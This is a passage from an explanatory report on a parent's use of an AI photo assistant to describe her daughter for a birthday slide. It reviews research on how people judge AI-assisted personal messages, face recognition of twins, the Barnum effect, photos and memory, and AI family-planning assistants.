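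Alex had either done all the work or none of it, so the experiment probably exaggerates the penalty for someone like Mayer, who says she did some of it. The experiment also mixes personal and professional messages. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) compared different tasks in six studies with 3,935 British participants, who were asked about people who used AI for anything from computer code and daily schedules to apologies, love letters and wedding vows. AI use often made a bad impression, especially for the personal tasks. *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* (Collins) reports that participants thought people who used AI for those tasks were less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. Participants were much more tolerant of AI for recipes and schedules, which roughly matches Stratton and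 Feinzaig's distinction between logistics and everything else.

People also judge AI users harshly at work, but not for every task. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants. In one, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than the other employees, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation. In another experiment, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and well suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails. An employer who wants emails sent may not care who wrote them, but a teacher who asks parents what makes their child special presumably cares who wrote the answer.

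### What recipients think of the same words

Recipients also value a message less when they think a machine produced it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants read AI-generated replies that expressed empathy. They rated identical replies as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that shared feelings or expressed care. A birthday slide offers praise rather than comfort, but it is also meant to show that someone cares.

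In *The illusion of empathy*, participants rated a message before and after they learned its source. Among the 40 people who learned that AI had written it, the average rating for authenticity fell from 3.78 to 2.08. Among the 40 who learned that a friend had written it, the rating rose from 3.83 to 4.35. The message had not changed, so learning who wrote it made participants revise their opinion of it.

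All this depends on disclosure, and people rarely suspect AI unless someone mentions it. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the group that heard nothing about AI rated Alex almost the same as the "human" group did, with a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. Participants who heard that the email might be AI-generated were moderately more critical. Zhu and Molnar calculated from the ratings that these participants put the chance of AI authorship at about 19%. The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 adults and messages that included a dating profile and an apology for a cancelled dinner. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people were still unsuspicious. Yet suspicion alone is enough to do harm. Rubin and colleagues found that participants who came to believe by themselves that AI had helped with a supposedly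 human reply felt less empathy and support from it.

A parent who uses AI therefore risks little by keeping quiet and much more by admitting it. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users can seem more articulate without penalty "unless they admit that they used AI". Mayer admitted it to a national newspaper. By her account, her husband still admired the slide after he learned about the app. That is a better reaction than these experiments would predict, but he is only one reader. The public learned about the AI at once and never saw the slide, so their reaction reveals much about Mayer's reputation but can't be a judgment of the slide's quality.

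### Why effort matters

The usual explanation for the penalty comes from signalling theory, which studies how people judge claims they can't check. A recipient can't see how much a sender cares, but a thoughtful message is evidence of care because it takes time and attention, which people tend to give to those who matter to them. AI can produce an equally polished message in seconds. A recipient who knows this can't tell from the polish whether the sender put any time or thought into the message, and so has less reason to believe the sender cares. Zhu and Molnar give the example of a handwritten apology, which is more convincing than a text message partly because it takes longer.

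Perceived effort seems to matter, but so does perceived sincerity. In their second experiment, Zhu and Molnar asked participants how much time and mental effort had gone into the message, and how accurately it reflected the sender's feelings. The "AI" group gave lower ratings on all three. The lower ratings for mental effort and accuracy together accounted for the whole penalty, so participants also doubted that the sender meant the words. Claessens and colleagues similarly concluded that outsourcing makes people seem less authentic and less concerned about the task.

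*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) studies creative work rather than messages, but it separates effort from other causes more clearly. AI-assisted work scored lower than human work for quality, authenticity and love (the sense that the maker had put passion and attachment into it). When the researchers controlled for perceived effort, the difference in quality disappeared, but the differences in authenticity and love remained. If the same is true of messages, a parent who proved that she had worked hard on an AI-assisted slide would raise people's opinion of its quality, but they would still see it as less authentic and loving than one made without AI.

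One weakness of such analyses is that participants rate effort and sincerity in the same sitting, so someone who dislikes the idea of AI may mark the sender down on both without one judgement causing the other. A better test would tell people how long the sender had taken and vary that separately from the use of AI. Kim (2026), in *Does it matter who wrote it?*, did this in a small self-published study. All 165 participants read the same thank-you note from a colleague. Kim told each of them that AI had written none, half or all of it, and that it had taken either 20 seconds or 20 minutes. Participants then rated how appreciated they felt from 0 to 10. The all-AI note scored 2.4 when it had taken 20 seconds and 5.8 when it had taken 20 minutes, still below the 8.4 for a note that a person had spent 20 minutes writing alone. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people and data collection is still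 under way, so these numbers may change.

People who judge effort by whether someone used AI can also be wrong. Bingjie Liu, a communication researcher, has found that people often work harder at refining an AI-assisted message than at writing one alone, according to Ohio State University. Nobody outside Mayer's family knows how long she spent on the slide after Dazzle answered, but her enthusiasm in the same article for doing things "in seconds" encouraged readers to assume she had spent little time on it.

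Some recipients take AI use as a sign of effort. Most of the people interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) thought that someone who consulted AI about a relationship was taking it seriously. One of them, Kelly, found out that her mother had asked AI how to communicate with her. "I almost wanted to cry right then," she said, because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her. All the interviewees had used AI for relationship advice themselves, so they were likely to be sympathetic. Mayer's case also differs from Kelly's because Mayer wanted help telling a teacher about her daughter, not help talking to her daughter.

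Reddit users are less forgiving. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) collected posts about romantic messages, and bad reactions to disclosed AI use far outnumbered good ones, although people who are upset have more reason to post. The paper suggests that partners reacted less to the AI itself than to what they thought it meant. Some saw it as a sign of care, while others felt the sender had handed off something they should have said themselves. Either reading could fit Mayer, who may have wanted a better slide than she could make alone or may have wanted to get it over with.

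### Whether help from a person is more acceptable

Help from another person seems to do nearly as much damage to a personal message as help from AI, which is roughly what one would expect if lost effort were the main problem. *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023), Ohio State University's announcement of a paper, describes an experiment led by Liu in which participants thought that a fictional friend who used AI to help write them a message had made less effort than one who wrote it alone. It reports no significant difference between help from AI and help from another person in perceived effort, satisfaction with the friendship or how appropriate people found the help. This doesn't prove that the two are equal, but it makes it unlikely that only help from machines causes offence.

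In *What if I Use Help for This?*, Wei, Kang and Liu asked 114 Americans about things friends do for each other, from recommending a film to painting a picture. Participants rated AI help 4.02 on average and human help 3.78, on a seven-point scale where 7 was most objectionable. They objected more to both when the activity called for sincerity or personal judgement. Those who minded one sort of help also tended to mind the other, with a correlation of 0.81. However, the human helpers were strangers in online communities such as Reddit. In *The illusion of empathy*, one group learned that an unknown person had written the message, and the message's authenticity rating fell from 3.80 to 2.15, about as far as it did for AI.

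So Mayer might have caused much the same offence if an assistant or publicist had written the slide. Help from her husband or the girl's grandmother would be different, because they know and love the girl and can add something of their own. These experiments didn't test help from family. Reif and colleagues found that AI users fared worse than employees whose colleagues had helped them, but asking a colleague is a normal part of most jobs.

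Senders mind hiding their use of AI more than using it. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) reports five experiments in which people who imagined using AI to write heartfelt messages felt guiltier than those who imagined writing them unaided. They felt just as guilty when a friend had secretly written the message, but not at all guilty when they had bought a greeting card with printed words, since nobody thinks the sender wrote those. At present, a sender who admits to using AI may feel better while the recipient feels worse. Recipients may one day accept AI, as they have long accepted printed cards.

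### Whether it helps to add something of one's own

Claessens and colleagues ran the test closest to Mayer's defence that she added points of her own. In what Gonzales, in *Slanguage*, calls a "best-case" scenario, a person used AI for ideas and feedback, did not copy its text, and was open about this. Participants still thought that someone who wrote a love letter, an apology or wedding vows this way was less moral, less warm and less authentic than someone who had not used AI. For code and recipes, they thought the person had made less effort but did not think worse of their character.

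This is bad news for Mayer, but it doesn't mean that her own contribution made no difference. The comparison was with someone who used no AI, so it shows that some penalty remains, not that it is as large as the penalty for copying. Other evidence suggests that the amount of AI matters. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers' opinions worsened more as the AI share of a text rose. Kim's participants rated the authenticity of the colleague's note at 7.7 when a person had spent 20 minutes writing it alone, 4.8 when AI had written half in the same time, and 2.2 when AI had written all of it in 20 seconds. Kim concludes that any AI at all contaminates a message, but the half-AI note still rated far above the one written entirely by AI, although the shorter time explains some of that difference.

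Who directed the writing may matter more than how much of it came from AI. *PeerPen* (2026) introduced a tool that helps people reply to others in online mental health communities. Users' sense that a reply was their own depended on who started and directed the writing, not on how much of the text AI produced. Mayer partly met this standard, since she decided what to ask Dazzle and what went on the slide. But her question was the one the teachers had asked her, and the app proposed the answer.

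*PeerPen* also distinguishes effort that gets in the way, such as not knowing how to begin, from the attention that makes someone feel supported. A parent who can't fit a description of her daughter into three bullet points has the first kind of problem, and few people would object to help with the layout, but deciding what to say about the girl requires attention to her. Mayer's complaint that the format was "laughably limiting" explains why she might have wanted an editor, but it is a weaker reason to ask for the content.

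Givi and colleagues advise people to use AI to get started and then add details that only they would know. In Mayer's account, the app supplied the private details and she helped shape them into a slide. None of these experiments includes an assistant that finds true but forgotten details in a family's own pictures. People might judge that use more kindly, because the details belong to the family and could not describe anyone else's child. They might also judge it more harshly, because they expect a mother to remember her daughter's inventions.

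### Whether the words or the relationship suffer

AI writing often does well when readers don't know its source. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, finds that people rate AI-generated language as more empathic than human writing, but rate a text as less empathic when they think it came from AI. In a randomised trial described in *Human 2.0?*, another review, AI suggestions also helped people reply more empathetically to others who wanted emotional support. Those who had found this hard at the start improved most.

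These results weaken the claim that AI generally makes personal words worse. But they don't show that Dazzle's three adjectives were a good description, because a slide about a child has to describe that particular child, and empathy ratings don't measure this. The girl's friends would be more likely to recognise her from the kindergarten projects than from the adjectives.

Garvey objected partly because she thinks a parent gains from spending time on the question. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI affects people who write about gratitude. It analysed the results of 401 adults, who spent at least 15 minutes either writing a thank-you letter or reflecting on what they were grateful for. The AI asked half of them questions when they got stuck, such as how a friendship had enriched a hobby, and offered the others words to finish their sentences.

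Most measures of well-being rose in all the groups. Writers who received ready-made words gained more in positive feelings than those who received questions, contrary to what Garvey would expect. But those who received questions felt more ownership of the result, and among the others, people who accepted more suggestions tended to feel less ownership and control. Negative feelings also rose, and the differences between the two kinds of help were modest. Every participant had AI, so the experiment can't show whether writing alone would have done them more good. It does suggest that a parent who wants help with a slide but wants it to feel like her own might do better to ask an assistant for questions than for ready-made words.

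Evidence about relationships is even thinner. Kim asked participants to divide an imaginary lunch break between working alone (−100) and joining the colleague who had sent the note (+100). They scored +15.6 when the colleague had spent 20 minutes writing it unaided, and −47.1 when AI had written it all in 20 seconds. The difference is striking, but the choice was hypothetical. To know whether AI harms a friendship or a family, researchers would have to follow real ones for months.

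### How many people share the critics' unease

The experiments show that the unease extends beyond people who post angrily on X. Zhu and Molnar recruited participants without mentioning AI, and those participants still reacted strongly when they learned it was involved. But an average rating isn't enough to work out what share of the public would mind a particular use. In the survey by Wei and colleagues, the average answer about AI help between friends was almost exactly the middle of the scale, and answers varied so widely that some respondents would have agreed with Garvey while others would have seen little to object to.

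Many people who dislike receiving AI-written messages probably send them. In November 2024, 46% of Zhu and Molnar's participants said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. They guessed that only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever done so. The national figure was probably lower than 46%, because the participants came from an online research panel where 72% had used a chatbot for some purpose in the past two weeks. Three months earlier, a nationally representative survey cited by Zhu and Molnar had found that 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI.

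Participants with household incomes above $100,000 used chatbots for messages on 2.8 days in the fortnight, compared with 1.9 days for those below $50,000, although the two groups used chatbots about equally often overall. This slightly supports Silberling's suspicion that wealthy people overestimate how much others want such help, but the link between income and using chatbots for messages was weak.

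Reif and colleagues found that frequent AI users were less likely to think other users lazy. If that is also true of personal messages, the penalty could shrink as more people use AI. Some of these findings are already two years old. The penalty could also last, since people have long had professional speechwriters and still expect a husband to write his own vows.

To measure the unease properly, a poll would have to describe the case in some detail, because people's general views on AI may not match their views on a particular use. Someone who says AI is bad for relationships may not object to a parent using it to find an old photo, while someone who says they are comfortable with AI may still object to a parent copying the three adjectives it suggested. A useful poll would show a representative sample several versions of the birthday slide, varying how much of it the parent had written.

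### What a ten-year-old might think

Almost all the participants in these studies were adults who imagined a situation, often one involving a stranger. Reif pointed out that her participants were giving a first impression of a stranger, and that the penalty might be smaller where people have a working relationship. After ten years with her mother, Mayer's daughter has plenty of other evidence about whether her mother cares, so she should infer much less from one slide than a reader who knew nothing else about Alex inferred from Alex's email.

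Closeness could also make it worse. Givi and colleagues found that people felt less guilty about AI-written messages to acquaintances than to close friends, presumably because they owe a close friend more. A child may expect her mother to know what makes her special, or she may be pleased that anyone remembered the snake denomizer. Her classmates would see the slide too, and they might enjoy a funny project more than a sincere paragraph. Adults' ratings of love letters don't show how a child or her classmates would react.

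A better study would recruit parents of nine- to eleven-year-olds and ask them to make a real birthday slide. Some would work alone and some with an old photo album. Others would use an assistant that found pictures but left the writing to them, and the rest would use one that suggested what to write. Researchers would record how long the parents spent and, a month later, what they remembered about their child. The children would say how well the slide described them and how it made them feel, both before and after they learned how their parent had made it. Classmates could try to guess which child each slide described.

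Zhu and Molnar calculated that they needed 164 people in each group to detect a moderate difference reliably, so these four groups would require about 650 families. The researchers would also need the parents' and children's consent to tell the children about the AI, since some might be upset. If the children still liked the assisted slides after learning how their parents had made them, and the parents remembered as much as those who had worked alone, Mayer would have a good answer to Garvey. If the children were disappointed, it would matter much less that the app had found the right projects.

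## Can an app know a child from her photos?

By Mayer's account, Dazzle found the "deeper threads" she was looking for in her daughter's old kindergarten projects. Finding a picture of old schoolwork is routine for a photo assistant, but telling identical twins apart is much harder. In 2022, US government scientists reported that none of the face-recognition programs they tested could do it. The link between a kindergarten project and a ten-year-old's character is an interpretation, and a parent may find it convincing even if it is wrong.

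### How a photo assistant answers a question

Dazzle has disclosed only parts of its design, so the following describes how photo assistants generally work. Before a user asks anything, the assistant finds the faces in each picture, and a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, often several hundred, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Software commonly compares two lists by treating them as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they have nothing in common. The assistant then groups faces that score above some threshold.

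The software still can't identify the person in a group of matching faces until someone names the group or the program works out the name from a caption or message. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* lists the names users give to face groups among the information used for Ask Photos, a feature that answers questions about a user's pictures.

Another model describes each whole picture, also as numbers, and the numbers for a photo of a girl holding a rabbit are close to those for the phrase "children with pets". Text-recognition software reads any words in the image, such as those on a poster or a label. The file usually records when the phone took the picture and often where. An app with access to someone's photos gets this information too, according to Apple's *Photos & Privacy*.

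When the user asks a question, the assistant turns it into numbers in the same way and fetches the pictures and text that match it best. It might search only the daughter's face group. "What makes her special" is hard to search for because it names no object, place or date, so a good system would probably break it into narrower searches about hobbies, schoolwork or animals. A language model then writes an answer from the results.

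Suppose the search returned six pictures from a petting farm, one of a painted cardboard box and one of two girls hugging. A language model could easily turn these into "an animal lover, creative and empathetic". That might be right, but the six farm pictures could all come from one afternoon, and the hug could have been the photographer's idea. The description would read just as smoothly either way, so a parent can't tell how much evidence there was unless the assistant shows the pictures it used.

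Dazzle's own statements fit this outline. According to *Думаете, галерея просто хранит фото?* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, the app looks for recurring places, activities, food, clothes, possessions and people, and it can process the time and location of each photo. The company promises that when a user deletes a photo, it will also delete the numerical version made for searching, which implies that the app searches by similarity. The company also says it creates no biometric identifiers from photos. This is hard to reconcile with the app recognising a particular girl, unless Dazzle defines the term narrowly or identifies her by something other than her face. All these statements date from the public launch, and the prototype of December 2025 may have worked differently.

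### Telling identical twins apart

The evidence supports Mayer's remark that most facial recognition can't tell her daughters apart. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested algorithms from companies and universities on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. NIST runs the main public tests of face recognition. The researchers set each algorithm's threshold so that it would wrongly match two unrelated people of the same sex only once in 10,000 comparisons. At that threshold, five of the most accurate algorithms wrongly matched identical twins at least 99.5% of the time. They wrongly matched 78% to 85% of same-sex fraternal twins, but at most 16% of brother-and-sister twins.

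The software fails because a network has to give similar numbers to photos of one person in different light, with different expressions and haircuts, so it relies on the features that stay the same. Identical twins share most of those. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) uses twins to measure how alike two different people can look. A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because the algorithms would then have rejected too many pairs of photos of the same person. A few algorithms rarely matched identical twins, but they were inaccurate and also failed to match pictures of the same twin.

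Children are a particularly hard case. Hanaoka and colleagues found that twins under 20 got higher similarity scores than older twins, whose faces have had more time to diverge. They suggested looking at details that genes don't determine, such as the pattern of pores, and mentioned an older patented method that needs about 120 pixels between the eyes. A close-up from a modern phone has more than enough, but a photo of a child at the far end of a classroom may not, and many networks shrink the picture before they analyse it.

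NIST's task was harder in one respect than Dazzle's. NIST's algorithms had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, using a fixed threshold. A family's photo assistant can compare a new picture with pictures of both girls and choose the closer match. Small differences may be enough for that, even if both scores are very high. *Twin identification over viewpoint change* (2022) compared a neural network with people on pictures of identical twins taken from different angles, and the network did better. But those people were looking at photos of strangers, and a mother would be better than they were at telling her own twins apart.

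The industry has not treated the problem as solved since then. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) list telling twins apart as a separate benchmark in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*. In a slide presentation, the face-recognition company ROC (2024) asks whether algorithms will ever be able to tell twins apart and adds the hint "metadata works, algos may never".

Metadata means information about a picture, such as its date or caption, and a family's camera roll has a lot of it. If one girl wore a red coat on Saturday and a caption identifies her in one picture, software can use the coat to identify her in that day's other pictures. When both girls appear in one frame, the software has to give them different names. Dates and places are less useful for twins than for other siblings, since twins often go to the same places on the same days, but they do help if the girls were in different classes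 or at different parties.

The kindergarten projects may have been easier still. Teachers often write a child's name on her work, or ask her to do it. If the name was visible in the photo, Dazzle could have matched the project to the right twin without analysing a face. That would be a good way to answer the teachers' email, but the app might then fail on an unlabelled picture of one twin in a swimsuit. Mayer says in her post that Dazzle distinguished her daughters, but not how, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it relied on their faces.

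One success would not be strong evidence anyway, because an app that guesses between two girls is right half the time. If Dazzle was initially thought equally likely to be able to tell the twins apart or to be guessing, one correct answer would raise the chance that it has the ability from 50% to 67%. Five correct answers in a row would raise it to 97%, since guessing would produce that result only once in 32 attempts. The 97% figure assumes that the five answers are independent. They would not be if the software had guessed once which face group belonged to which twin, because that guess would make all five answers right or all five wrong.

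Mayer had a second chance to check the app's description, because the teachers wanted a birthday slide about each girl. She could have asked Dazzle the same question about the twin sister and compared the answers. If the app had described both girls as empathetic, creative animal lovers, it might have been describing a mixture of the two. Mayer's post doesn't mention an answer about the sister.

### Three traits and a snake denomizer

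In 1949 the American psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment that explains why "empathetic, creative and an animal lover" might please a parent without revealing much about the child. He gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what looked like an individual assessment, but all 39 were identical. Forer had taken most of the sentences from a newsstand astrology book. They described the student as, for example, needing other people's approval and tending to be self-critical. The students rated how well the description fitted them from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3.

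Psychologists later called this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. People accept general descriptions as personal, especially when the description is flattering and seems to come from someone who has studied them. Most of the sentences were true of the students, but they mistakenly took this as a sign that Forer had learned something about each of them individually.

A description made up of three pleasant traits can fit many children. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of ten-year-olds are empathetic, 50% are creative and 60% are animal lovers, and that having one trait makes a child no more or less likely to have the others. Then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 18%, have all three, which is four or five children in a class of 25. The traits may well go together, since a child who is gentle with people is often gentle with animals, and then more children would fit. With these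 percentages, it could be as many as half the class.

Parents also judge their own children generously. If 90% of them would call their child empathetic, 80% creative and 70% an animal lover, and we again assume the answers are independent, about half would accept the whole description. An app could then give every customer the same three words and impress about half of them. This doesn't show that Dazzle did so, and it may have had hundreds of pictures of the girl with animals. But although Mayer felt the answer was perfect, according to the *Times*, her reaction isn't evidence that it was specific to her daughter, because Forer's students were nearly as satisfied.

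The kindergarten projects are much better evidence, since few other children can have made a "snake denomizer". A model that only looked at an odd cardboard machine might call it a robot or a toy. A language model can invent a strange name, but it's very unlikely to invent one that a mother recognises. The app probably read the name somewhere, perhaps on the project itself, in a caption, or in a message if the prototype had access to messages.

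If Mayer's account is accurate, the app recovered a real detail. That detail may fit only one child, although the twins might have made the project together, or many of their classmates might have built playgrounds for animals. It is less certain what the detail reveals about the girl. Mayer says the app connected the projects to who her daughter is today, but such connections are easy to make in hindsight. A machine that does something to snakes could foreshadow an animal lover, an engineer or a child who worries about people getting bitten, and the app or its reader can pick whichever fits the ten-year-old. A fairer test would give the software only the kindergarten pictures and ask it to predict what she would be like in fourth grade.

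### What photos do for memory

Photos can be very effective at bringing back memories. In 2007, Berry and colleagues studied a woman with severe memory loss after an inflammation of the brain. She wore a SenseCam, a small camera that automatically takes hundreds of pictures a day. After looking through the pictures, she could recall about 80% of recent events. With a written diary, she could remember about half of an event, and a month after she stopped rereading the diary, she remembered nothing of the event. She was only one patient, and her memory problems were far worse than a busy parent's, but most people have had an old photo remind them of an afternoon they hadn't thought about for years.

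This supports Mayer against critics who say the app did her remembering for her. If a picture of the snake denomizer reminded her of the day her daughter brought it home, the app supplied the cue but the memory was hers. If she still had no memory of the project after seeing the picture, she was learning about her daughter from the app, not remembering. Either would help a parent write a slide, and her word "forgotten" could describe both. A parent's camera roll may even contain schoolwork the parent never looked at properly, because a teacher sent twenty pictures on a busy day and the phone saved them all.

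Taking photos may also contribute to forgetting. In 2014 the psychologist Linda Henkel led students around an art museum and asked them to photograph some objects and only look at others. The next day they remembered fewer of the photographed objects, and fewer details about them. This memory impairment disappeared when students zoomed in on part of an object. *Snap & Write*, a paper on students who photograph lecture slides, reports that later researchers have found the same impairment with smartphone cameras and in both immediate and delayed tests.

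In three experiments reported in *The cost of saving* (Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman, 2025), people looked at art on a computer or their own phone and saved some of it. They remembered the saved images less well, however they had saved them. Screenshots were especially harmful to memory, although they take less effort than a photo. These results are evidence against the idea that taking photos impairs memory because handling the camera distracts people. People may instead rely on the device to keep the image and put less effort into remembering it. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) suggests that this may happen automatically, because people have come to associate screenshots with not having to remember.

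If so, the parents who save the most schoolwork would have the most use for an app that finds it again, and might also remember less of it unaided. But these results probably don't apply directly to Mayer's family, because Henkel told her students what to photograph, whereas parents choose. In experiments published in 2017, Barasch and colleagues let people take pictures freely. Those with cameras recognised more of what they had seen than those without, but less of what they had heard. In *Capturing the Experience*, a museum study, taking photos lowered people's scores on a first memory test, but their scores fell less by a later test than those of people who took none. A parent who photographs a cardboard machine because her daughter is proudly explaining it may remember the machine better and the explanation worse.

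### True details and plausible stories

Cues can also create memories of things that never happened. In the best-known demonstration, researchers told adults that they had been lost in a shopping mall as children. A quarter of the participants came to report some memory of it, as did 35% in a recent, larger replication, according to *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024). In another experiment the paper describes, half the participants developed full or partial memories of an invented event after seeing a faked childhood photo and trying to imagine the scene over three interviews.

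Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how AI-altered pictures affect people's memory of the originals. They showed 200 American adults 24 images, including wedding, travel and news photos, for two minutes. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes, viewed one of four versions of the images, all labelled as enhanced, and answered questions about the originals. One group saw the same images unchanged. Another saw a set in which AI had edited 12 of the images, for instance by changing a woman's expression or adding a military vehicle. The other two groups saw short AI-generated videos made from either the original or the edited images.

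People who had seen only the originals gave an average of 2.3 false answers about those 12 images. The edited images raised this to 3.8, and videos of the edited images raised it to 4.6, about twice the average for the originals. People who saw these videos were also more confident in their false memories. Labeling the images did not prevent the effect, but people learned from the label only that AI had enhanced the images, not what had changed.

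The participants were remembering strangers' pictures they had seen a few minutes earlier, while a mother knows much more about her own child. There is also no sign that Dazzle altered Mayer's photos. The study is more relevant to phones that quietly retouch pictures as they take them, because an assistant searching the camera roll years later will treat the retouched version as a record of what happened.

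An experiment that Lindsay and colleagues published in 2004 is a closer parallel to an assistant that answers in words, because its photos were genuine. The researchers asked students to recall three events from their early schooldays. The students' parents had confirmed two of them, and the researchers had made up the third, in which the student put toy slime in a teacher's desk. Some students received a class photo from the year of the supposed prank. About two-thirds of them reported some memory of it, compared with about a quarter of those who had no photo. The photo gave students real faces and a real classroom to picture when they imagined the prank, though it didn't show the prank itself.

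A photo assistant can combine the same ingredients by accident. It might find a real photo of a child beside a paper snake and write that she was fascinated by reptiles that year, when the teacher had told every child to make a snake. Her mother may still come to remember the fascination and tell her daughter about it. The daughter, who was five at the time, would have little chance of correcting her.

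Mayer can check that the projects exist by looking at the pictures, and could find out who made them by asking a kindergarten teacher, but she has no similar way to check whether they are the beginning of a "deeper thread". Her husband's amazement suggests that he recognised the details, or at least believed them, but he could judge what they meant no better than she could.

### What a camera roll leaves out

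Even a perfect search can only find what someone photographed. Parents take pictures of birthdays, holidays and finished projects, but rarely of an argument in the car or a child who has gone quiet. Much of what makes a ten-year-old special, such as her jokes or the questions she asks at bedtime, doesn't show up in photos. What Howell's sons told her while they watched television in the dark would not be in any camera roll.

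A love of animals shows up easily in photos, as do paintings and costumes, but empathy usually doesn't. If a girl sits with a lonely classmate at lunch, she does it at school, where her parents aren't present and anyone else is unlikely to be taking pictures. Of the three traits in Dazzle's answer, "empathetic" probably has the least evidence to support it, and it is also the one a teacher could best confirm.

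The camera roll also gives more weight to whatever happened in front of a camera. One weekend at a farm can produce more pictures than a year of reading, so an assistant that counts pictures could easily conclude that a child who mostly reads is mainly interested in farm animals. A child's tastes also change faster than the archive does. According to InternetUA's account of the TechCrunch journalist's trial, Dazzle missed that a child could already roller-skate. That looks like a similar error, since pictures from before she learned stay in the roll.

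A camera roll still records what a child's parents thought worth keeping. An answer drawn from Mayer's photos would describe her daughter partly as Mayer sees her, which is close to what the teachers asked for, though it would be limited to the moments when Mayer had her phone out.

### How to test it

The twins claim would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could recruit families with identical twins and ask the parents to label 20 pictures that the app had not seen, each showing only one twin and taken on a different day. An app that guessed would get about 10 right, and would get 15 or more only about 2% of the time. Researchers should then repeat the test after removing dates and locations and covering any names. If the score fell to about 10, the app had been using those clues rather than the twins' faces. Parents may not care how the app tells the twins apart, but they would learn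 from the test when to distrust its answers.

Researchers should test whether the app's descriptions are specific by asking parents to recognize their own child. The app could describe five children of the same age, and each child's parents would read all five descriptions without names and choose one. A parent who guessed would be right one time in five. The test could be run once with traits only and once with details such as the projects, after removing anything that identified the family, like the name of a pet. Teachers and friends should try it too, because they know sides of the child that her parents didn't photograph.

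A parent may accept a false detail as a memory, so researchers should check memory separately. Before showing parents any photos, they could give them a list of old projects, half real and half plausible inventions, and ask which ones they remembered. Later they would show the photos and explain which projects they had made up. The less often parents "remembered" the invented projects, the more their recognition, including Mayer's of the snake denomizer, would count as evidence that an app had found something true.

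Mayer never compared Dazzle with half an hour of scrolling through her own phone, which most parents can already do. An assistant would show more than the value of looking at old photos only if it found true and telling details that a scrolling parent missed, or found such details much faster than the parent could.

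## Does AI lighten the planning that falls to mothers?

An assistant could be worth having if it saved a parent half an hour, even if it found nothing she would have missed. Saving parents time was Mayer's main argument for Dazzle, and she kept making it after the backlash. *How former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer sees AI assistants fitting into busy women's lives* (Summers, Yu and Lim, 2026) describes her NPR interview of November 2 as a conversation about AI assistants and "lightening the load of emotional labor".

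Parents say AI saves them about an hour a week, which is believable, although nobody has measured it directly. There is no good evidence that AI changes how much of a family's planning falls to the mother. Critics who say Mayer is solving the wrong problem, a criticism that appeared in an Alpena News headline, mostly care about the mother's share.

### Four steps and a library book

In *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019), the sociologist Allison Daminger calls the mental load "cognitive labor" and divides it into four steps: anticipating a need, identifying ways to meet it, deciding among them and monitoring the result.

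A small school problem shows how the steps differ. Lisa Green, a trainee paediatrician in Kansas City, Kansas, has a five-year-old son, Fitz, who came home from school upset one evening because he couldn't borrow a library book until he returned his last one. Fitz had brought home a printed schedule showing that books were due on a different day each week, but the family had not realised this. Green appears in a *New York Times* report on family assistants, reprinted by The Straits Times as *Can AI apps be a mum’s second brain?* (2026).

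| Step | What the library book requires | What an assistant can do | What a parent still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating | Knowing which day the book is due this week | Read the schedule and send a reminder the evening before | Photograph the schedule, and notice if the school replaces it |
| Identifying options | Finding out whether the family can renew the book or pay for a lost one | Search the school's emails and draft a question to the librarian | Check that the answer is right for this school |
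| Deciding | Choosing who looks for the book and packs it | Suggest whichever parent is free | Agree to the suggestion or change it |
| Monitoring | Making sure the book went back | Ask whether someone returned it | Look in the school bag and answer the question |

Green's family failed at the first step, where an assistant can help most. Companies market their assistants for this step. Fambot (2026) promises to read every school newsletter, put the important dates on the family calendar and text parents a plan each evening, without anyone having to forward emails. Ollie, the assistant Green uses, is advertised as able to "automate the mental load", for example by remembering that a child's friend has a birthday coming up and choosing a gift. These descriptions cover what the companies want to build, but not how often the apps miss something.

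An AI assistant that occasionally misses a date may save a mother very little time. Suppose a newsletter takes five minutes to read and the app's summary takes one. If she trusts the summary, she saves four minutes. If she also reads the newsletter to check for missing dates, she spends six minutes instead of five. She can quickly check a date the app has put on the calendar, but to find one it has left out, she has to read the newsletter herself.

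Setting up an assistant takes time too, and the job often falls to the person with the least time to spare. *Alexa, How Do I Stop This Meltdown?*, in The Persistent, gives this as a big reason why women have not taken up such tools, and its writer says she felt overwhelmed by the options whenever she thought about starting. Once the app is running, somebody has to keep it accurate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a mother named Lovell who uploads the family's calendars to an app called Maple, which turns them into events and assigns chores. "I manage the digital brain of the family," she says of herself and her husband, "and he manages the body." When he asks for the names of a friend's parents, she tells him to check Maple.

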